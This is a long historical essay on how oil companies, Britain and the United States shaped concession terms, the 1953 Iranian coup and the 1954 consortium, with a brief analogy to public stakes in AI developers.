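The best evidence is a set of internal drafts for the 1933 contract. Iran wanted more production, while the company wanted to limit it and to keep its accounts private. Its accountants therefore looked for a royalty that would give Iran little reason to press for more oil. They hoped that "the cause for any desire to examine accounts would disappear". One of their two formulas was:

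K = RP + 20AS/P

K is the total payment to Iran in pounds, R the royalty per ton, P the number of tons produced and A the company's profit in pounds. A pound contained 20 shillings, so 20A/P is the profit per ton in shillings, and S is the amount Iran would receive for each of those shillings. As production rises, the royalty part of the payment grows, but the profit part shrinks because the same profit is spread over more tons.

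The other formula worked similarly but stopped the profit payment if profit per ton fell too low. In the accountants' example, with a profit of £5 million, Iran would receive £1.15 million whether the company produced 3 million tons or 5 million.

The company took the same approach to jobs. It promised to replace foreign staff with Iranians who had the necessary skills and experience, but a private report said that "this will, of course, never happen". One manager suggested a formula linking the number of foreign employees to spending and production, so that the company could later explain why the results had fallen short.

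These papers are strong evidence of what the company intended but weaker evidence that it succeeded. Under the final contract, Iran received 4 shillings for every extra ton, with no deduction as production rose, so it still had a reason to ask for higher output.

The illustrative barrel supports part of Shafiee's argument. With the tax rate fixed at 50 percent, the government receives between $0.75 and $0.91, depending on the posted price and how the royalty is treated. Choices that look technical could therefore change the government's revenue as much as openly changing the tax rate.

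Edith Penrose put more weight on bargaining power, arguing that the companies could hold down a government's share because they could inflict a disastrous economic loss on its country. In McMillan and Waxman's model of this idea, each side gets what it could earn without a deal, plus a part of the remaining profit that depends on its bargaining strength.

Suppose the government could earn only $0.20 on the barrel by itself, because it has few buyers, and the company could earn $0.20 by investing elsewhere. If they are equally strong bargainers, they split the other $1.20 evenly and each gets $0.80. If new buyers raise what the government could earn alone to $0.60, its share rises to $1.00. In this account, the two sides' alternatives determine the division, and the formula mostly records the result.

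Bargaining power probably explains the large changes, including the move to an equal split in 1950, better than formulas do. Formulas mattered more between those changes, when a company could shift money by changing a definition or a price. But they did not keep politics out for long. Iran canceled its concession after years of argument over the words "net profits". The posted price helped governments unite, because it was public and a cut hurt them all alike. Shafiee allows for this, noting that opponents could take a formula apart and propose another.

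## How Britain and the United States owned, used and protected their oil companies

A government that argued with an oil company over a formula was often also dealing with the British or American government. Britain owned a majority stake in Anglo-Persian. The United States tried and failed to buy into the Saudi concession in 1943, but its diplomats helped the oil companies enter new areas, and two presidents weakened an antitrust case against the companies.

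### Britain's majority stake

In 1912 Anglo-Persian had oil but was desperately short of money. *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion* (Henry, 2021) argues that Charles Greenway, who ran the company, won official support by linking its commercial interests to the Foreign Office's political concerns and the Admiralty's need for fuel. Churchill then took Greenway's argument to Parliament. The Press Association's *Persian Oilfields* reports that he told MPs in June 1914 that buying shares in Anglo-Persian would keep Shell from taking it over and let the government control the price of fuel oil.

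The £2.2 million was new capital for the company. The government put £2,000,000 into ordinary shares, £1,000 into preference shares and £199,000 into debentures, a form of loan, as The Spectator (1914) reported. The company would use part of the loan to repay about £136,000 it had recently borrowed for development work, a minister explained in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914). The Admiralty also got a multi-year contract for oil, at a price it kept secret.

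The secrecy annoyed the MPs who had to approve the money. In the July debate, recorded in Hansard, one MP suggested that a large steamship company could already buy oil at 35 shillings a ton for up to five years. Shell was willing to let the government publish what it had offered the navy, but Churchill still refused to discuss prices. Other MPs called the investment a gamble on a single proven well. George Lloyd asked whether the government would defend the oil fields after investing £2 million in them, since the purchase added to Britain's military liabilities in the Indian Ocean. Britain eventually did defend them, by invading Iran in 1941.

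The government appointed two directors, and either could veto any decision of the board. The other directors could appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty, but these were the departments that gave the government's directors their instructions, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1922). On paper the veto had no limits. In a letter to the company in May 1914, however, the Treasury promised to use it only on matters of general policy, such as:

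- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the company or a change in its status
- new exploitation and the sites of wells
- sales of crude or fuel oil to foreigners, and unusual long contracts with others that might endanger the Admiralty's supply

The Treasury would not make this a binding agreement, but it assured the company that it would interfere as little as possible in ordinary business.

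Later ministers seem to have taken the promise seriously. In 1929 critics wanted the government to force Anglo-Persian to cut the price of petrol. The prime minister refused and explained why by publishing the Treasury's letter for the first time, in Hansard (1929). He also said British prices were no higher than world prices, though the companies had based their figures on American prices, much as the Gulf-plus formula did. The Treasury owned most of a company with very cheap Iranian oil, but British motorists got no discount. A public stake in an AI developer could likewise leave its prices and customers unchanged if the government made a similar promise.

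### The American attempt of 1943

The American attempt grew out of the companies' requests for help. The war had cut King Ibn Saud's income from oil and from pilgrims to Mecca, and in 1941 he asked Aramco for $6 million on top of the nearly $3 million it had advanced him the year before. Socal, one of Aramco's two owners at the time, asked President Roosevelt to lend the king the money. Roosevelt thought the law did not allow it and had Britain pass on part of an American loan instead, according to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*. The British advanced the king about $34 million from 1941 to 1943.

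The companies now worried that Britain would get the credit and eventually the concession. In February 1943 Texaco's chairman offered to set aside an oil reserve that the American government could buy from cheaply if it aided the king directly. Roosevelt approved direct aid that month under Lend-Lease, the wartime program that supplied American allies.

Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, wanted the government to own the oil. The military chiefs also asked for a government corporation to acquire foreign reserves, and on June 30 Roosevelt created the Petroleum Reserves Corporation. In August Ickes asked Socal and Texaco to sell the government all of Aramco at cost. Herbert Feis, a State Department adviser who took part in the talks, said this was far more than the companies had been seeking.

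The companies refused. Ickes reduced his bid to a majority of the shares and then to one-third, which would have left Socal and Texaco with a third each. They refused that too, and by November 3 the talks were over.

Socal and Texaco feared that a government partner would put them "at war" with the rest of the oil industry. When the talks leaked to the press, other companies accused Roosevelt of using the war to nationalize oil. An analysis from the majors' side in November 1943 called for the government to back American companies against foreign rivals and protect them from antitrust law, but never to own or run oil operations abroad.

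The State Department agreed that oil in private American hands was just as available in an emergency. It was also preparing oil talks with Britain. Murray, in *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations*, feared that buying into the companies might conflict with those talks and recommended that the department advise against further negotiations with the companies. According to a letter in State Department records, Ickes answered that Ibn Saud had told Socal he would welcome the American government as a partner.

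Ickes next planned a government pipeline from the Persian Gulf to the Mediterranean. The association of independent American oil companies called it a "fascist approach", and in March 1944 an industry council demanded an end to the corporation. Roosevelt shelved the pipeline that spring, and the corporation gradually stopped operating.

The purchase probably failed mainly because the companies refused to sell. The talks had collapsed before the State Department advised against further talks and before the fight over the pipeline. Socal and Texaco were able to refuse because they had secured direct aid for the king almost six months before Ickes made his offer. Roosevelt could have threatened to stop the aid, but this would have hurt the king, whose goodwill the concession depended on. Ickes's terms were also much less attractive than Britain's in 1914. Anglo-Persian got new capital that it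 badly needed, while Ickes asked Aramco's owners to give up a very valuable concession for what they had spent on it.

### Diplomacy

American diplomats had more success in opening areas that other governments wanted to keep for their own companies. After the First World War, they could threaten to keep foreign companies off public land in the United States, where those companies wanted to drill. The Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 barred a foreign company from holding a lease there if its home government denied similar rights to Americans.

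The Netherlands was then planning to give a rich concession in Sumatra to a company half owned by Shell. The State Department protested, and the Interior Department refused Shell a permit to explore in Utah. In 1927 the two governments reached a deal that let American companies explore in the Dutch East Indies and restored Dutch rights in the United States.

In Iraq, the obstacle to American companies was a 1920 agreement in which Britain and France had divided the prospective oil between them. The State Department demanded an "open door", or equal access for companies of every nationality, though officials knew that only American companies were in a position to take advantage of it. They told Exxon that they could not support one company alone, so several American companies negotiated together and eventually got 23.75 percent of the Iraq Petroleum Company.

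In return, the Americans had to sign the Red Line Agreement. The State Department had urged them to avoid restrictive terms, but it approved the agreement's terms. Gulbenkian wrote, "Never was the open door so hermetically sealed." The department also helped Socal, which had not signed the agreement, to enter Bahrain. The department's representative in London pointed out how liberal American law was toward foreign companies, implying that this could change.

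In August 1944 the United States and Britain signed a general agreement on oil. The wording was vague, but Ickes expected it to end restrictions such as the Red Line. The agreement would also have set up a joint commission to forecast world supply and demand and recommend how to match them. American domestic producers suspected another attempt at government control, and the Senate never acted on the treaty. The majors continued to decide among themselves how much each country would produce.

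The oil companies sometimes wanted the State Department's support without its ideas. When France protested in 1947 that Exxon and Mobil were shutting it out of Aramco, Paul Nitze, a State Department official, saw advantages in having one of them sell its share of Iraqi oil to the other. The seller could then have joined Aramco without breaking the Red Line Agreement, and the majors would have had fewer joint interests. The two companies had already rejected this idea, and they went ahead with their own plan while the department answered the French protests.

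### The cartel case, 1952 to 1968

American antitrust officials suspected that the joint ventures American diplomats had helped create were part of a criminal conspiracy. The FTC's staff filed their report on the oil companies in October 1951. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, warned the commission that publication might seriously damage American policy in the Middle East, and in June 1952 President Truman asked it to keep the report secret. He later accepted a version with deletions, which a Senate committee published in August, according to the FTC.

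By then Truman had also ordered an investigation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that examines evidence in secret and decides whether to bring criminal charges. The grand jury demanded papers from 21 companies. The Dutch government told its companies to hand over nothing, and the British government told Anglo-Iranian not to hand over anything unrelated to business in the United States without British permission. Anglo-Iranian protested to the court, citing Britain's economic, strategic and political interests, and the judge canceled the demand, The Press reported.

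In January 1953 the dispute reached the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials discuss foreign and military policy. The council had before it a set of papers known as NSC 138/1. The main one, *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*, by the Departments of State, Defense, and the Interior, called American oil operations "for all practical purposes, instruments of our foreign policy" toward the oil states of the Middle East.

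The departments expected Europe and the United States to need 6.2 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1975. They thought only Venezuela and the Middle East could supply it, and only American and British companies could raise production there fast enough. They also thought that people abroad would see an indictment of the companies as almost a conviction, and that it might encourage Venezuela or the Middle Eastern states to nationalize. They admitted that Washington had no formal control over much of what American businesses did abroad. It needed the companies' trust to work with them, and prosecuting them as criminals would not help.

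The same officials warned against dropping the case. The United States was telling the world that its economy succeeded because companies had to compete. If it dropped the case against its largest oil companies, people abroad might see this as hypocrisy and grow more distrustful of capitalism, which could hurt the oil companies too. State and Defense therefore recommended a civil suit, in which the government could seek changes in the companies' practices without accusing anyone of a crime. They hoped it would end in a settlement, with fewer sensational disclosures than a trial. Interior agreed with the analysis but took no position on the recommendations.

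The evidence of harm was thin. In the State Department memo *Additional Material on Foreign Reaction to U.S. Actions in Regard to Oil*, Evans conceded that no one could be certain what effect a criminal trial would have. Some of his examples came from an employee of the Trans-Arabian Pipe Line Company, whose account he called "hardly a disinterested report". He also wrote that the government's own prosecutor had been making statements in court that appealed to opponents of oil imports, and he expected more of this at a public trial. He felt he could not mention this reason to the council. According to State Department records, the department's Latin American bureau wanted no case of any kind, while another official wrote a memo on why the government should not "whitewash" the matter.

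The Department of Justice thought the cartel itself endangered national security. It called the companies' agreements "private treaties" between firms that put profit first, and argued that the agreements discouraged drilling at home and left the country dependent on oil that an enemy could cut off. It also accused at least three American companies of overcharging a government aid agency by about $70 million over three years. Because a grand jury worked in secret, the department saw less risk of inflammatory publicity than its opponents did. It expected a criminal case to take 12 to 15 months and a civil case four to six years.

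Truman chose the civil suit. Leonard Emmerglick, the prosecutor in charge, later testified that Truman had told him he was acting with great reluctance and was relying on General Omar Bradley's assurance that national security required the change, rather than on his cabinet's advice. Truman's *Letter to the Attorney General on the Grand Jury Investigation* (1953) made the offer conditional on the companies handing over the documents the grand jury had demanded. The companies rejected it, but the new Eisenhower administration filed a civil suit in April anyway. Phleger, in *Civil Anti-trust Oil Case*, recorded that the attorney general had left out Aramco, Anglo-Iranian, Shell and three other companies at the State Department's request. This left the five American majors as defendants.

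The suit soon conflicted with American policy in Iran. After the coup there in August 1953, Washington wanted the five companies it was suing to join a consortium that would produce Iranian oil. In December the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told the National Security Council (1953) that this policy went against the antitrust laws. The secretary of state and his deputy agreed that he was substantially right. The companies then warned the American negotiator that progress would suffer if the government actively pressed the suit. In January 1954 Brownell advised that the consortium would not in itself break the law.

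The government could have exempted the consortium openly under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but Brownell would then have had to report to Congress at least every three months on the harm to competition. Emmerglick inferred that the administration wanted to keep Congress out of the matter. However, the administration did brief nine congressional leaders, and none objected.

Once Brownell had approved one joint production venture among the defendants, he could hardly ask a court to break up the others, and he accepted that the suit would have to concentrate on marketing. Kaufman (1977), in *Oil and Antitrust*, describes this as attacking "the tail but not the head or body of the energy tiger". Several defendants agreed to consent decrees, which are court orders that the two sides negotiate. The case ended in January 1968, after almost fifteen years.

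The decrees left the companies' joint ventures in place. Kaufman notes that in 1966 a Justice Department lawyer identified those ventures as the real source of the companies' power. Emmerglick called the decrees "cosmetic", which may be a little harsh, because Exxon's lawyers told the Justice Department in 1968 that the company's decree still guided its operations abroad.

### Who used whom?

Scholars disagree about the balance of power between the American government and the oil companies. Krasner, in *Defending the National Interest*, argues from fifteen case studies that the American state pursued national aims of its own, which the interests of a class or pressure group cannot explain. David Painter's *Private Power and Public Policy* (1986) describes a partnership in which the government made foreign countries safe for American oil companies and relied on the companies to carry out much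 of its oil policy. Robert Engler, in the *New Republic* article that led to *The Politics of Oil*, gives the companies the leading role and argues that the industry had become a system of "private government" at home and abroad.

In 1943, US cabinet secretaries and military chiefs tried to buy the whole Saudi concession against its owners' wishes. They would hardly have done so if the companies had been directing policy, so the attempt supports Krasner's claim that officials had aims of their own. But the attempt failed, and the outcome looks more like the partnership Painter describes. The US government provided money and diplomatic support, and the companies kept all the shares, much as the majors had recommended.

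The 1953 decision is harder to interpret because the security officials and the companies wanted nearly the same thing. Truman's reliance on Bradley suggests that he was not simply doing the companies a favor. Exxon also told the State Department that it had no particular commercial interest in joining the Iranian consortium, but an Exxon director later said the company had a real interest in keeping the Soviet Union from dumping Iranian oil on the market.

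The companies also found the government's request useful. According to Howard Page's second-hand account, Aramco's owners told Ibn Saud that they were going into Iran only because Washington had asked them to, and he accepted slower growth in Saudi output.

Krasner's view that the state pursued its own aims also does not explain why the State and Defense Departments got to define those aims. The government was divided, and the Justice Department, which lost the dispute, also claimed to be defending the national interest.

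Disputes between the government and the majors are better evidence of who had power. The majors refused to sell shares in Aramco in 1943 and rejected the exchange of Iraqi shares in 1947. In 1954 antitrust officials wanted companies without other large Middle Eastern holdings to restore Iran's production, but such companies got only the 5 percent set aside for independents. Page later agreed that this was "window dressing".

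But the majors did not always win. In the late 1950s Eisenhower limited oil imports to protect domestic producers, even though the majors had plenty of cheap foreign oil to sell. Engler's view therefore seems too strong for American oil policy as a whole, because the majors had to compete with thousands of voters and smaller firms in states such as Texas. Painter's account fits policy abroad best, but the partnership was uneven. Officials could decide that Saudi Arabia or Iran needed more revenue, but they depended on the companies to produce and sell the oil, so the companies could set many of the terms.

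## Iran, 1951 to 1954: a nationalization that was reversed

On May 1, 1951, the shah of Iran signed a law nationalizing the country's oil industry. By the end of the year Iran had taken over the wells and the world's largest refinery, but it was exporting no oil. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had lost its property in Iran, but outside the country it still had the tankers, the customers and the help of the other major oil companies, which had given it much of its control over Iranian oil.

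### The grievances and the law

For years the British government had collected more in tax on Anglo-Iranian's profits than Iran received for the oil. The totals for 1933 to 1948 come from the historians Painter and Brew in *The Oil Issue in Iran*, and the rounded figures for 1948 come from Kanwar.

| Who received the money | 1933–1948 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| British government, in taxes | £118.3 million | £28 million |
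| Anglo-Iranian, as net profit | £115.2 million | £24 million |
| Iran | £69.4 million | £9 million |
| **Iran's share of the total** | **23%** | **15%** |

An equal split like Venezuela's would have given Iran about £30 million in 1948. The British government also received dividends as the majority shareholder. It was limiting the dividends companies could pay in order to ease Britain's financial crisis, and this reduced Iran's income because part of Iran's payment depended on dividends.

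The company's behavior in Iran caused as much anger as the money. In 1950, 80 percent of its unskilled workers had no company housing, while the British staff had swimming pools, tennis courts and a cinema. Painter and Brew write that the company bribed members of parliament and newspaper editors. Kanwar considers such charges unproven because the supposed evidence was never open to public scrutiny. But he also quotes the British ambassador, who wrote in July 1951 that he now had most of the "important and compromising documents" in his own archives.

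In 1949 Iran's finance minister asked for an equal split. Anglo-Iranian had a reason to refuse that Aramco did not, because British law gave no credit for foreign taxes and the company would have had to bear the cost itself. It offered to raise the royalty from 4 shillings a ton to 6 and to pay more from its reserves and dividends, which would have raised Iran's income for 1948 and 1949 from £22.7 million to £41.6 million. The Mossadegh Project's *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran* reproduces a message in which the company's chairman, Sir William Fraser, told shareholders that no oil-producing country in the Middle East had better terms at the time.

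Nationalists in parliament blocked a vote on the offer, which left the old concession in force until 1993. A parliamentary committee under Mohammad Mosaddeq, an aristocrat and lawyer who led the nationalist movement, rejected the offer in December 1950. That month Aramco agreed to split its profits equally with Saudi Arabia. Kanwar says Anglo-Iranian had also offered Iran an equal split, but the Iranian government did not make it public. Brew (2024), in *Oil and the US Decision to Overthrow Mosaddeq*, says the British insisted on a division of profits that neither Iran's prime minister nor the Americans could accept. On either account, the Iranian public knew of no British offer as good as the Saudi deal.

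In March 1951 a supporter of nationalization assassinated the prime minister, Ali Razmara, who had just spoken against it. In late April parliament chose Mosaddeq for the post, and he accepted on condition that it pass the nationalization law. He later wrote that his purpose was "getting rid of the domination of a great world power", so more money alone was unlikely to satisfy him.

Britain and the United States accepted that a state could nationalize property if it paid compensation, but not that Iran should run its own oil industry. Gregory Brew explains in *Petroleum and Progress in Iran*, an interview with Hošman (2023), that the two governments looked for a kind of nationalization that would leave the companies in control.

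### The boycott

Iran seemed to be in a strong position. Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951) reported that Anglo-Iranian's wells produced a tenth of the world's oil and that the refinery at Abadan could process 500,000 barrels a day. British and American officials said in public that Iranians could not run the industry, but Brew found that they admitted in private that Iranians could. *Divvying Up the Loot* (Norouzi and Norouzi, 2019), a chronology sympathetic to Mosaddeq, reports that oil company experts who inspected the installations in February 1954 were surprised to find them in excellent condition and nearly ready to start up.

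Iran struggled to get its oil to buyers. It had no pipeline to a foreign market, and the companies behind the boycott owned or chartered nearly all the world's tankers. Hungary and Poland wanted half a million tons of cheap Iranian oil but could not get the ships. The Soviet Union had only 28 tankers of its own (Brew, *The Collapse Narrative*, 2019). A refinery that cannot ship its products soon fills its storage tanks and has to stop. Iran's output fell from 2.5 million tons in June 1951 to 470,000 in July, and Anglo-Iranian withdrew from the country that year (The Press, *Oilfields in Kuwait*, 1951).

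The company also claimed that it still owned the oil. It threatened private buyers and governments with lawsuits for handling stolen goods, and it went to court in Aden, Italy and Japan. Even a buyer who found a tanker could lose the cargo. The American government asked the independents not to buy Iranian crude. In the first year, Iran's only foreign sale was 300 barrels to an Italian merchant ship, according to the Embassy of Iran in Kuwait (2025). Kanwar puts sales over the whole dispute at 132,000 tons, about what Iran produced in a day and a half in early 1951.

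Meanwhile, the companies pumped more oil elsewhere. By late summer Kuwait was producing at a higher rate than Iran had in its record year of 1950. In February 1952, The Minneapolis Star's *Roll Out the Barrels* put the loss of Iranian oil at 635,000 barrels a day and the increase elsewhere at 835,000.

| Year | Iran | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Output of 242 million barrels, or about 660,000 a day | – |
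| 1951 | Exports fall from over 600,000 barrels a day to zero | Middle Eastern output grows by about 10% |
| 1952 | Output of 10.6 million barrels, or about 29,000 a day; almost no exports | Middle Eastern output grows by about 10% |
| 1953 | Almost no exports | Middle Eastern output grows by about 10% |

Anglo-Iranian owned half of Kuwait's production and had a share in Iraq's, so much of the oil that replaced Iran's was its own. It lost 15 million tons of Iranian crude, but its total sales fell by only 2 million tons, from 38.5 million. Its long-term contracts with Exxon and Mobil already had a procedure for reducing deliveries in an emergency. The American government also helped by asking the companies to organize supplies jointly during the Korean War, under a committee led by an Exxon vice president. It had to set antitrust law aside to allow this.

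The majors had feared that other countries would copy Iran. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq might have helped Iran, but instead they sold more oil because the boycott had stopped Iran's sales. Brew told Hošman that this extra income was one reason they did not nationalize.

The boycott might not have held much longer, however. In February 1953 the CIA estimated that Iran could sell 3 to 7 million tons a year, or 10 to 22 percent of its production rate in early 1951, if it offered steep discounts and used tankers outside the majors' control. But the American agency that monitored oil supplies saw no market for the oil and thought Mosaddeq would need two years to win back Iran's customers.

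### An economy without oil

Oil had provided between a third and a half of the Iranian government's budget and 60 to 75 percent of the country's foreign exchange, depending on the estimate. In July 1952 Mosaddeq briefly left office, but huge demonstrations in Tehran forced the shah to reinstate him. He then began planning to do without oil revenue.

His government devalued the currency, restricted imports with quotas and tariffs, and promoted other exports. It covered part of its deficit by printing money, which increased the amount in circulation by 20 percent between July 1952 and January 1953. Two good harvests also helped, since agriculture made up about 80 percent of the economy. The oil industry employed some 50,000 workers and had few links to the rest of the economy.

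Economists still disagree about whether Iran could have carried on without oil. Patrick Clawson and Cyrus Sassanpour argue that by 1952–53 its budget and balance of payments were sustainable without it. Kamran Dadkhah describes recession, inflation and shortages, and M. G. Majd considers much of the data behind the optimistic view unreliable. Kanwar, who reviews the debate, leans toward the pessimists. *The Collapse Narrative* suggests that the policy might have worked if Mosaddeq had kept the country politically stable.

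The boycott had apparently not bankrupted Iran by August 1953. The American embassy, which had little reason to flatter Mosaddeq, reported that month that his government could avoid an acute financial crisis "for an indeterminate period". But the boycott had weakened support for Mosaddeq, and leading merchants had sent the shah a gloomy report on the economy as early as April 1952. Iran had nationalized its oil partly to earn more from it, and because of the boycott it was now earning almost nothing.

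### The failed offers

Most offers to Mosaddeq accepted Iranian ownership of the industry but left foreigners in control of it. The World Bank tried to arrange a compromise in 1952, but it shared the companies' view that somebody else would have to run the industry for Iran.

In its last weeks, the Truman administration made a more generous offer of $100 million to Iran if Mosaddeq agreed to a settlement and let the major companies restart exports. Mosaddeq wanted the money and was willing to sell to foreign companies, but he objected that Iran could not set its own price or decide how much to export.

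Compensation was the bigger obstacle. Mosaddeq was willing to pay for the company's physical property, which Brew values at about $30 million. Britain also wanted the profits the company would have made until the concession expired in the early 1990s. By American estimates, this could come to more than $1 billion.

Norouzi and Norouzi write that Mosaddeq agreed to let the World Court decide how much Iran owed but asked Britain to state its maximum claim first, and that Britain did not reply. Kanwar sees Mosaddeq's inflexibility as a major cause of the crisis. His request was reasonable, though, because losing in court could have cost Iran over thirty times what he thought it owed.

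Britain was in no hurry because oil from Kuwait and Iraq protected Anglo-Iranian from serious losses, and British officials hoped the Americans would eventually help them remove Mosaddeq. The United States pressed Britain to lower its claim but never broke with it over the boycott, Britain's main source of leverage.

### The coup of August 19, 1953

Britain had wanted to replace Mosaddeq since 1951, and it had many allies among Iranian politicians, businessmen and tribal leaders. After Iran expelled the British in October 1952, Britain proposed a joint coup to the United States, but the Truman administration declined. Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA's director, told the British that they might manage to remove Mosaddeq but would never get their own man "to stick in his place".

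The Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953 and decided on a coup in March or April. By then Mosaddeq had lost many of his allies, including Ayatollah Kashani, a cleric with a large following. In late February Mosaddeq also broke with the shah, and he escaped over a fence when a crowd organized by his opponents attacked his house.

The planners chose Fazlollah Zahedi, a former general, as the next prime minister. Persuading the shah to cooperate took months, and Loy Henderson, the American ambassador, suggested replacing him if he refused. The first coup attempt failed on August 16, and the shah spent a few days in exile. On August 19 rival crowds fought at Tehran's main radio station and in its central squares. Troops loyal to the shah and Zahedi surrounded Mosaddeq's house with armored vehicles and captured him after a long battle. A military court later sentenced him to three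 years in solitary confinement. Gasiorowski (1987), in *The 1953 Coup d'Etat in Iran*, describes the coup as the first time the United States had used covert action in peacetime to overthrow a foreign government.

The CIA and British intelligence organized and paid for the operation, while Iranian officers, politicians, clerics and crowds carried it out. Some revisionist writers, including the former Iranian diplomat Darioush Bayandor, argue that the Iranians mattered most and the foreign role was minor. In *Oil Crisis in Iran* (2021), the historian Ervand Abrahamian argues that without the CIA, the shah and the clergy would not have taken part and nobody would have coordinated the tank officers. *Communism, Cold War, and the 1953 Coup* (Azizi, 2024) reports that most scholars reject the revisionist account.

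Abrahamian may slightly overstate his case about the clergy, since Kashani had his own reasons to oppose Mosaddeq and helped organize the crowd in February. But Zahedi had already led several failed attempts against Mosaddeq before the CIA joined in. American money and planning therefore seem to have been necessary for the coup to succeed, though Mosaddeq's Iranian enemies were also indispensable. Britain's role is the hardest to judge because the British government has declassified so little.

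### Why the United States joined in

In 1989 the State Department published a volume of records on Iran for these years that contained nothing about the coup. In 2017 it released a second volume of about 300 documents. Brew thinks the new documents mostly confirmed what historians already believed about how the coup happened. They added more about the reasons for it, and showed that Washington had considered removing Mosaddeq at various times in 1951 and 1952. Abrahamian finds that they show the United States was deeply involved in Iranian politics from the beginning of the oil crisis, which earlier historians had overlooked.

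Mark Gasiorowski has long explained the decision by fear of communism. Iran had a long border with the Soviet Union, and the CIA had been adding staff in Tehran since 1950 as the communist Tudeh Party grew. In early 1953 Mosaddeq became more lenient toward the party because he was losing his other supporters. But the CIA had infiltrated the Tudeh and reported that it was not ready to challenge the government. After studying the 2017 records, Gasiorowski concluded that officials had no strong evidence that a communist takeover was near.

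Abrahamian argues that the main aim of the 1953 coup was to keep Iran from controlling its own oil. In Democracy Now!'s *Newly Declassified Documents Confirm U.S. Backed 1953 Coup in Iran*, he says that Eisenhower rarely intervened in discussions, and that when he did, it was about oil. In March 1953, for example, Eisenhower worried that a deal too favorable to Iran might upset concessions in other countries. Critics reply that the world had plenty of oil and that the administration never consulted the companies in early 1953. These are good arguments against the idea that the United States wanted Iran's oil for itself, but they are weaker against the idea that it wanted to protect concessions elsewhere, because a successful nationalization would have threatened those even during a glut.

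Brew's explanation, in *The Collapse Narrative*, is that officials expected Iran to fall apart without oil revenue and thought communists would benefit. Henderson called Iran a "sick country" and saw Mosaddeq as one of its sickest leaders. In January 1953 Allen Dulles, soon to be head of the CIA, and others had the agency's official estimate changed to warn of a breakdown of authority if current trends continued beyond the end of 1953. Nobody described this collapse clearly, and Dulles ignored analysts who disagreed. The theory still fits the plan for after the coup, which was to support the new government with aid until oil revenue returned.

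Fear of collapse does not explain why the Americans refused to help Mosaddeq. If their only aim had been to keep Iran's government solvent, they could have given him money or encouraged American companies to buy his oil. On March 4 Eisenhower said that if he had $500 million to spend in secret, he would give $100 million of it to Iran. But Henderson had warned that aid without a suitable oil agreement might undermine the principles of international economic relations. The administration turned down Mosaddeq's requests, then gave Zahedi $45 million after the coup.

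American officials apparently wanted Iran to have oil revenue, but only on terms that would not encourage other countries to nationalize. In 2019 Brew did not count regaining control of Iranian oil among the main concerns, but his 2024 article presents the coup as an effort both to fight communism and to control Iran's oil. This combined explanation fits the evidence better than any single motive.

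### The consortium of 1954

Anglo-Iranian hoped to return alone, but American officials thought Iranians would never accept that. The officials asked the five American majors to join a consortium, even though the companies did not need more oil. Herbert Hoover Jr., an engineer and the son of the former president, led the negotiations for the United States. Norouzi and Norouzi report that he took the job on the condition that the big companies make room in the market for Iranian oil and that the Justice Department stop pressing its cartel suit against them.

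Fraser wanted half of the consortium for Anglo-Iranian and settled for 40 percent. The five American majors took 8 percent each, and in 1955 each gave up one percentage point to the independents.

Fraser also asked the other companies to pay $1.267 billion for their 60 percent. They agreed on $600 million, of which $90 million was in cash and the rest came from a charge of 10 cents a barrel. The new members were thus paying Anglo-Iranian for access to oil that legally belonged to Iran. Fraser also wanted Iran to provide 110 million tons of free oil, worth over $1.4 billion, as compensation for lost future profits. Iran eventually agreed to pay £25 million, or $70 million, over ten years.

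The nationalization law stayed in force because American officials feared the public reaction if Iran repealed it. Iran also kept domestic fuel sales, a small refinery and the Naft-e-Shah oil field. The consortium won the right to run the main fields and the Abadan refinery for 25 years, with options for another 15. It operated through two companies under Dutch law, and its members decided among themselves how much to produce. The Iranians asked for more than half of the profits, but Howard Page of Exxon refused, and they got the equal split their finance minister had sought in 1949.

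Hoover admitted privately that these terms were worse for Iran than the offer Mosaddeq had turned down in early 1953, which would have let Iran manage the industry. He feared that Iranian control of production would soon lead other countries to nationalize. When the Iranian negotiators asked how much oil Iran could sell by itself, the answer was, "As much as you can pour in your hat." The shah told Henderson in April that he could never accept the companies' plan, but his government needed the money and had no other way to sell its oil.

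Mosaddeq asked from prison why each company was so eager for a share of Iranian oil if the world no longer needed it. The companies' official reason was that Washington had asked them to join. But a share also gave each company a vote on how quickly Iran's output would grow, which affected the price of the oil they produced elsewhere.

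## How producing states took control, 1960 to 1980

In 1954 Iran regained its oil income only by letting foreign companies run the industry again. Twenty years later the same companies were negotiating to keep buying oil from fields they had just lost.

The producing states gained control over prices, fields and supply at different times, and a government could have one without the others. In 1951 Iran owned its wells but found no buyers. In 1970 Libya withheld oil by ordering a company to pump less, although it did not own the fields. In October 1973 the Persian Gulf states set the price of their oil while foreign companies owned the wells.

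### What had changed since 1951

By the 1960s producing states could negotiate with more oil companies. ENI, Italy's state oil company, was short of crude and offered better terms than the majors. In 1957 it agreed to share a new venture equally with Iran's national oil company. Iran would take half of the profit as tax and then half of the rest as an owner, or 75 percent in all.

Such deals mattered more as examples than as sources of oil. *The owners of the world's petroleum resources*, a history of these years, finds that less than 20 percent of the oil moving between countries bypassed the majors in the late 1960s. In 1972 the majors still produced 73 percent of the oil outside the Communist countries. But they refined only 56 percent of it, and the companies that refined the rest might buy crude directly from a government.

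Governments also had more people who understood the oil business. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Iraq, Libya and Nigeria founded national oil companies between 1960 and 1971. In 1969 Nigeria ordered foreign companies to train and hire many more Nigerian managers and technicians.

The law had also moved in the producing states' favor. In December 1962 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 1803, which recognized the permanent sovereignty of peoples and nations over their natural resources. The Assembly accepted that a state could expropriate foreign property in the public interest if it paid "appropriate compensation". The American government took this to mean prompt, adequate and effective payment, but the resolution did not include those terms. The resolution was not binding and did not help states sell their oil, but it made nationalization harder to treat as theft.

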